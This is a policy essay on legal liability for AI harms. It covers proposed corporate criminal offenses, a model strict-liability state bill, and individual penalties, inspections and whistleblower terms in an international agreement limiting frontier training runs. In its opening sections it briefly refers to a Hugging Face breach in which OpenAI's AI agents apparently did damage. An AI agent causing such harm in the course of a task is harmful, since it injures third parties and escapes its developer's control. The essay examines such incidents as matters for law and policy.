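Darryl Slabe, a former Australian policy adviser, agrees that criminal law should apply but would use it against companies. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), he explains why prosecutors would struggle even to charge OpenAI. American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on its behalf, and English law does so for crimes its senior managers commit. Both require a human with a guilty mind, and in this case there may not have been one.

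The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating a company's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then make no difference to its guilt. He also thinks courts would struggle to decide what state of mind to infer from an AI's behavior.

Slabe would instead copy a British offense under which a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. In his version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

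In the Hugging Face incident, this would avoid the question of who intended what. If the threshold were low enough, prosecutors could quite easily prove that OpenAI's agents did the damage, and OpenAI would have to defend its precautions in public. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, which would allow no such defense, because convicting a careful company would weaken the message of a conviction and could discourage useful work.

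Requiring a defendant to prove that it took care is easier to accept for a company than for a person, because a company can't go to prison and keeps the records of its safety tests, which an engineer who has left may be unable to see. Slabe says a company's conviction would still affect its officers' careers and reputations. That may be true, but a board can protect an executive it values from those effects.

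### Strict liability without a crime

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, rules out prison. States that adopted it would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes their models cause, however careful the developers had been. Courts already apply this rule, called strict liability, to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

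The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Victims wouldn't have to prove anyone was careless, and the developer couldn't argue the AI acted on its own. If several companies contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies could then divide the cost among themselves.

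| | Hawley–Murphy | Slabe's offense | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | Criminal and civil | Criminal | Civil |
| Does carelessness matter? | Yes, prosecutors must show that safeguards weren't reasonable | Yes, the company must show that it took care | No |
| Would it cover a breach like Hugging Face? | Yes | Yes, if the harm threshold were low enough | Probably not |

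The Hugging Face breach would probably not qualify as a catastrophe because nobody is known to have died and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. Under the bill, a developer whose model caused $990 million in property damage would owe nothing, but one whose model caused $1.01 billion would be liable for the whole amount. Victims of smaller incidents would have to rely on other laws, which the bill leaves in place.

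Strict liability avoids most of the arguments about unclear standards, since no jury has to decide what was reasonable. Ohm also recommended it for AI developers at the hearing. A company that knows it will pay for any catastrophe has a reason to find the best precautions itself, including ones no regulator has thought of. But the judgment-proof problem remains, because a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

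The bill may also make individuals liable. It defines a frontier developer to include any "person" who controls such a company through day-to-day authority over the development or release of AI models. It exempts passive investors and individual board members without that authority, which suggests that board members who have it could be liable. A chief executive who personally directs model releases might therefore owe damages even if they did nothing wrong.

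A court might read the definition more narrowly and apply it only to parent companies. If it did apply to executives, they could lose everything, and the penalty would depend on whether their company's models caused a catastrophe rather than on how careful they had been. Executives would still have some reason to take care, because safer models cause fewer catastrophes. Like penalties on safety staff, the penalty could also drive out the people most worried about a catastrophe.

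Another clause bans contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to anyone who isn't a frontier developer. It seems to target AI companies that push responsibility onto their customers. Read literally, it could also void insurance, since insurers take on liability by contract. It wouldn't stop the company from paying its own executive's damages, because the company is a frontier developer. The executive would then lose money only if the company couldn't pay.

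## Writing personal penalties into an international AI agreement

American and Chinese laws have little effect on laboratories in each other's countries. An international agreement could require each country to punish its own people for the same acts, as several arms control treaties do. Governments accept this more readily than foreign sanctions or an international court, because their own prosecutors and judges stay in charge.

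### Treaties that make states prosecute their own people

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the most detailed duties of this kind. Under Article VII, each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to the state itself, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide for governments joining the convention, particularly emphasizes these criminal laws. The laws must also cover citizens abroad, so a Dutch chemist who made nerve agent in a country outside the convention would still be breaking Dutch criminal law.

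The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, tracks seven basic measures that every member should have, including penalties and the rule on citizens abroad.

| What members had reported | 2021 report | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A law with all the basic measures | 119 | 130 |
| A law with some of them | 39 | 36 |
| No law | 35 | 27 |

The older figures come from OPCW (2021) and the newer ones from OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). After 28 years, a third of the 193 members still hadn't reported a complete law, and the number with any law had grown by only two in a year (OPCW, 2025). These figures also rely on members' own reports, and of the 27 members with no reported law, only nine answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

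Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 requires "penal sanctions" for people who use, make or trade antipersonnel mines. Roughly 70 of its members have passed a law specifically for this, and several dozen others consider their existing laws sufficient. The older Biological Weapons Convention is vaguer. The passage that CBW Events quotes requires members to take "any necessary measures" and doesn't mention criminal law.

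The UN Security Council went further in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those that never joined a weapons treaty. The resolution requires governments to outlaw attempts by private people and groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. More than 180 governments have sent the Council at least one report on their laws, though some of those laws have large gaps.

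Copying one of these clauses into an AI agreement would be easy, but passing the national laws needed to enforce it could take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress didn't pass the matching criminal law until October 1998. AI can change a lot in eighteen months, so an agreement should require members to pass their laws before it takes effect.

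### Why governments rarely prosecute their own officials

No international body appears to publish a worldwide count of prosecutions under these laws. The OPCW's seven measures concern what a law contains, so a country can satisfy all of them without ever charging anyone. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act allows life sentences, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* mainly covers declarations, inspections and licensing.

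The few well-known cases mostly involve private people, whom the prosecuting governments had no reason to protect. In 2015 a British court sentenced a Liverpool man to eight years in prison for trying to buy the poison ricin online. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies over undeclared shipments of chemicals to Syria, including isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin, and gave two managers suspended sentences. Colombian courts have convicted guerrillas of laying mines.

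Governments are less willing to prosecute suspects who worked for them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, confessed on television in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted without its permission, but a trial might have shown how much the army knew. Germany had no such secret to protect, and in 2008 a German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, an engineer who had worked with Khan's network, to five and a half years in prison.

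Russia's criminal code bans chemical weapons, yet its authorities refused to open a criminal case over the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted two months after Khan's confession, excludes officials who follow orders, because it covers only non-state actors and defines them as those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

An AI agreement would have the same problem. Chinese prosecutors answer to the Communist Party, so they would be very unlikely to try someone for carrying out the Party's instructions. An American president could order the Justice Department not to bring a case, or pardon the defendant afterward.

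One partial solution is a duty to extradite or prosecute. Under the UN Convention against Torture, a member that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must put him on trial or send him to a country that will. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, had lived in Senegal for more than 20 years when the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Senegal had to do one or the other. A special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make foreign travel risky for an official who had ordered a forbidden training run. But presidents and foreign ministers normally have immunity from foreign courts while in office, and Habré's case shows how long a reluctant host can delay.

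### What draft AI agreements contain

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

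Article IX of the draft requires each country to have an agency that can "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from doing forbidden research, such as finding ways to train powerful models with far fewer chips. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but Scher and colleagues don't specify them. They point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and imprisonment for leaking nuclear secrets. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense.

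The draft requires each country to ban certain training runs and to report and halt any it discovers, but the article on training doesn't separately require countries to punish the people responsible. The draft also doesn't mention penalties for government officials. It would therefore require a penalty for an engineer who published a forbidden algorithm, but not clearly for a minister who ordered a secret training run.

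If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, other member countries could also impose "asset restrictions" and "visa bans" and, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions" such as sabotage or military strikes. Members promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions. Read literally, this promise doesn't cover visa bans and asset restrictions, because the draft treats them as milder steps to try first. A country that bombed a data center could therefore have more protection from retaliation than one that froze an official's bank account. This is probably an oversight, and one extra clause would fix it.

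Scher and colleagues also see a use for rewards. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $1 million a year to work on something else would cost $5 billion, less than 2 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2024. The payments would remove one reason to join a secret project, though they wouldn't stop someone who wanted to build superintelligence for its own sake.

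The "conditional AI safety treaty" recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) has no clause on penalties for individuals. Public institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and governments would have to pause development of any model whose risk an institute found unacceptable. States would bear "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions".

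The terms that Finke (2026) recommends in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* don't include personal penalties either. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But an official who expects a secret training run to stay secret has little reason to worry about the country's reputation, and might worry more about a personal penalty that could come years later.

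### Personal measures that governments already use

The United States prosecutes people who smuggle AI chips to China in breach of its export rules. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged two Americans and two Chinese citizens over shipments that included about 400 Nvidia processors. The next month, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up.

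These cases show that a government will prosecute people over AI hardware when it wants the rule to work. China opposes the American export controls and has no reason to help enforce them, so prosecutors mostly reach sellers and middlemen outside China. The rule also changed quickly. On the day the Justice Department announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Hsu had no such approval, but prosecutors have a harder time presenting a sale as a grave threat when the government plans to license similar ones.

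China has sanctioned American defense executives, mainly over arms sales to Taiwan. In December 2025, after the US approved about $11 billion in sales, China sanctioned 20 companies and 10 executives, including Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which builds AI-controlled weapons. The executives can't enter China, and any assets they hold there are frozen. This probably affected Luckey very little, since Anduril doesn't sell to China. Sanctions on a company can do much more harm if it depends on Chinese parts. Skydio, an American drone maker, had to ration batteries after China sanctioned it in October 2024.

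China also restricts the movements of its own AI specialists. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country while it reviewed Meta's purchase of the company as a foreign takeover, not as a safety matter.

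Exit bans would weaken two parts of an AI agreement. A foreign travel ban adds nothing to the punishment of someone who already can't leave their country. Scher and colleagues also want members to give asylum to people who expose secret projects, but that doesn't help a researcher who can't leave. An agreement could forbid exit bans on anyone who has contacted inspectors, though a government could easily invent another reason for the ban.

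### Enforcement or hostility

Countries have reacted badly to personal sanctions they never agreed to. In March 2021 the EU sanctioned four Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. China responded the same day by sanctioning ten Europeans, including five members of the European Parliament. Two months later the Parliament froze its work on a large investment agreement with China, and the agreement has never taken effect. Although the EU's sanctions had nothing to do with investment, they helped stop the deal.

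Sanctioning an official can also make talks harder. The United States sanctioned the Chinese general Li Shangfu in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and kept the sanctions in place when he became defense minister in 2023. That June, China cited the sanctions when it refused to let him meet the American defense secretary. If Washington sanctioned the official in charge of China's AI program, it might have trouble reaching that person in an emergency.

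Arrests can provoke retaliation against the arresting country's citizens. In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the technology company Huawei, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them for almost three years. It released them within hours of Meng's release in September 2021. China denied that the cases were connected, but few people outside the country believed it.

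China has sometimes accepted personal penalties when it had a say in them. It voted for the Security Council resolutions that froze the assets of Iranian and North Korean officials. But those penalties fell on foreigners, and a government will object less to those than to penalties on its own officials. Besides giving China and the United States a vote, an agreement would therefore have to settle in advance which acts could lead to a listing, what evidence would be enough and what the other side could do in response.

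### A hidden training run

Suppose the United States and China adopt the limit of 10^24 computing operations. A laboratory in China secretly uses 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025, for a run five times the limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 such chips would take two years to reach the limit, so 1,600 would reach it in about a week and finish the run in about five weeks. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

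An engineer wrote the training code, and the laboratory's director approved the run. Depending on the version of the story, the director either acted alone to get ahead of rivals or was told to proceed by a government official. A former researcher at the laboratory tipped off an American diplomat.

| | Home prosecution | Foreign designation | Joint panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the breach | Chinese police or regulators | American intelligence | Inspectors, with tips from both governments |
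| Whom it would probably name | The director or the engineer | The director and perhaps the official | Whoever the records show gave the order |
| What survives if China withdraws | Only what China chooses to keep | The whole listing | The findings, and any penalties the agreement preserves |
| Likely retaliation | Little | Listings or detentions of Americans | Less, if China had accepted the rules |

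If the director acted alone, prosecution in China could work well. China would have its own reasons to punish someone who had endangered the agreement, and its police could arrest the director and search the laboratory at once. But the American government couldn't easily tell whether the defendant was guilty, because Chinese courts convict almost everyone they try and can close trials that involve state secrets.

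If the official gave the order, the same system would probably try either the engineer or no one. An American listing could name the official. Under the stay-or-leave condition, the listing would also keep working after China left the agreement, because leaving wouldn't unfreeze an account in New York. But the official may have no such account, and the United States might refuse to publish evidence that could expose the researcher who talked. China could then call the accusation a fabrication and list American executives in return.

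Those executives have very different amounts to lose in China. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so a Chinese listing would hurt its chief executive much less. If the hidden run had been American, the threat of a Chinese listing would have deterred some companies more than others.

A joint panel could test the American claim before anyone published a name. Scher and colleagues provide for "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a suspected site within 24 hours. But their governing council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. They modeled the idea on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters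 of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member of the convention had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, probably because governments feared revealing intelligence or facing an inspection in return.

Changing the default wouldn't stop a powerful country from disabling the panel. The World Trade Organization made its rulings binding unless every member agreed to reject them. The United States blocked new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few were left to hear cases. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, ending the panel's work. An AI panel would need permanent funding and members who stayed in office until they were replaced. China or the United States could still refuse to let the panel's inspectors in, but the refusal would at least be public.

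The inspectors might also prove the breach without finding out who ordered it, because someone could delete the messages in minutes but would struggle to move 1,600 chips in a day. Scher and colleagues would require each country to file a register of its large chip clusters every 90 days. An agreement could also require a named senior official to sign the register, as chief executives sign company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The official would be guilty only if they knew the register was false, so a government could protect itself by choosing a signatory who didn't know. The agreement could make this harder by requiring whoever controls the national AI budget to sign.

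The best arrangement would probably use all three in order. The panel would establish the facts, and China would then have a fixed time, perhaps six months, to prosecute those responsible. Other members could list them only if China failed to prosecute, which would give China a reason not to protect them. The weak point is deciding whether a prosecution was genuine, as it was for Guinea and the International Criminal Court. The panel should judge that too, because the United States would have an interest in calling any Chinese trial a sham.

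### Offenses and proof

The law should punish only clear acts, such as knowingly starting, ordering or hiding a run above the limit, or lying to inspectors about one. The American law on chemical weapons was written so broadly that prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who put chemicals on the mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, burning the lover's thumb. Bond received a six-year sentence, but the Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014 because Congress hadn't clearly meant the law to cover such local crimes.

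Two rules in Scher and colleagues' draft would be dangerous in a criminal court. Under the first, any AI development that exceeds the draft's limits without permission is presumed to aim at superintelligence. That presumption may be sensible between governments, but a prosecutor could use it to convict an engineer who had miscounted computing operations, without proving intent. The second lets the head of the technical body lower the training limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency, so a run that was legal when it began could break the rules halfway through. Individuals should answer only for the limit in force when they started, unless they ignored an order to stop.

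Naming people on the basis of intelligence reports alone would often mean naming innocent ones. Suppose American agencies watch 200 Chinese sites, two of which hide forbidden runs, and they flag 90 percent of guilty sites but also 5 percent of innocent ones. On average, they would flag about ten innocent sites and two guilty ones.

| Invented example | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
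|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 2 | 198 | |
| Flagged by intelligence | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Still flagged after an inspection | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |

The last row assumes that inspectors confirm 90 percent of the guilty sites they visit and wrongly condemn 1 percent of the innocent ones. If the United States published the directors' names before the inspections, it would accuse, on average, about ten innocent people and fewer than two guilty ones. Each false accusation would also give China a reason to doubt later ones. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections in a country each year, enough for the 12 or so flagged sites.

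### Mild penalties, self-reporting and removal

The penalties should increase with the seriousness of the act.

| Act | Possible penalty |
|---|---|
| Reporting a permitted run late | A warning or a fine at home |
| Knowingly starting a run above the limit | A large fine and a ban from frontier AI work |
| Ordering or hiding such a run, or lying to inspectors | Prison at home, or a foreign listing if the home country doesn't act |

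A mild penalty for small breaches gives a government less reason to defend its people and the accused less reason to hide evidence. It also leaves room to threaten a harsher one. An engineer who already expects 20 years in prison for starting a banned training run risks no further punishment by lying about it.

People who report themselves should have most of their penalty removed. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden run, the penalty would need to be cut by more than 80 percent, by the same arithmetic as for engineers who report their mistakes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have governments set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, and would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, including by criminal charges. But it doesn't clearly give immunity to an engineer who took part in a forbidden run and then exposed it, even though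 that engineer may be the only person who can prove who ordered the run.

The director should probably get less leniency than the engineer, because someone who can order a run could otherwise train the model, copy it and then confess. Any reduction in the director's penalty should depend on handing over every copy and helping inspectors find out who else has used the model. Inspectors can't be certain that no copy remains, so the director should lose the reduction if one turns up later.

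A foreign listing should end when the person or the country has corrected the breach. The list should state the conditions for removal from the start, such as stopping the training run, surrendering the model and answering the panel's questions. The panel should review each name every year. Otherwise a listed official has no more reason to cooperate than the Iranian scientists who were told only that the bar for removal was very high.

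Penalties on a whole country can take years to lift. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 over its use of chemical weapons. The Executive Council adopted a draft decision to restore Syria's rights, sponsored by 66 countries, in July 2026, according to Libnanews' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). By then the government that had used the weapons was gone. To get the people who broke the rules to help repair the damage, an AI agreement would need to offer them some relief sooner.

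### Leaving the agreement

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice before a country could withdraw. During that time, the country would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Finke recommends only four months, so that members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement started building a competitive data center. The fastest large data center so far took about four months to build. Most of the 86 international agreements that Finke uses for comparison have longer notice periods.

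Either period is far longer than the hidden run, which passed the limit in a week, so a country could give notice and train a forbidden model before it left. The criminal laws and the panel's powers should stay in force until the last day, and the agreement should state that people remain liable for anything they did before then, even if no investigation had started. This wording would avoid a dispute like the one in Rodrigo Duterte's case. It may take years to discover a secret run, so a time limit on prosecution of about ten years would be more useful than a short one.

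Mongolia or Canada could enforce that clause against a traveling Chinese or American official even if the official's own country had repealed its law. But small countries would hesitate to arrest a powerful neighbor's citizen after what happened to Kovrig and Spavor. If many members froze the official's assets at once, they would share the risk of retaliation. The promise not to retaliate that Scher and colleagues propose could cover the freeze, although it would no longer bind a country that had left the agreement.

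The clause would also do nothing about training that began after the country left. The Mine Ban Treaty's duty to prosecute has the same limit. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave six months' notice of withdrawal in 2025 because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. None of their leaders was escaping prosecution, and once the countries had left, the treaty no longer required them to punish anyone for laying mines.
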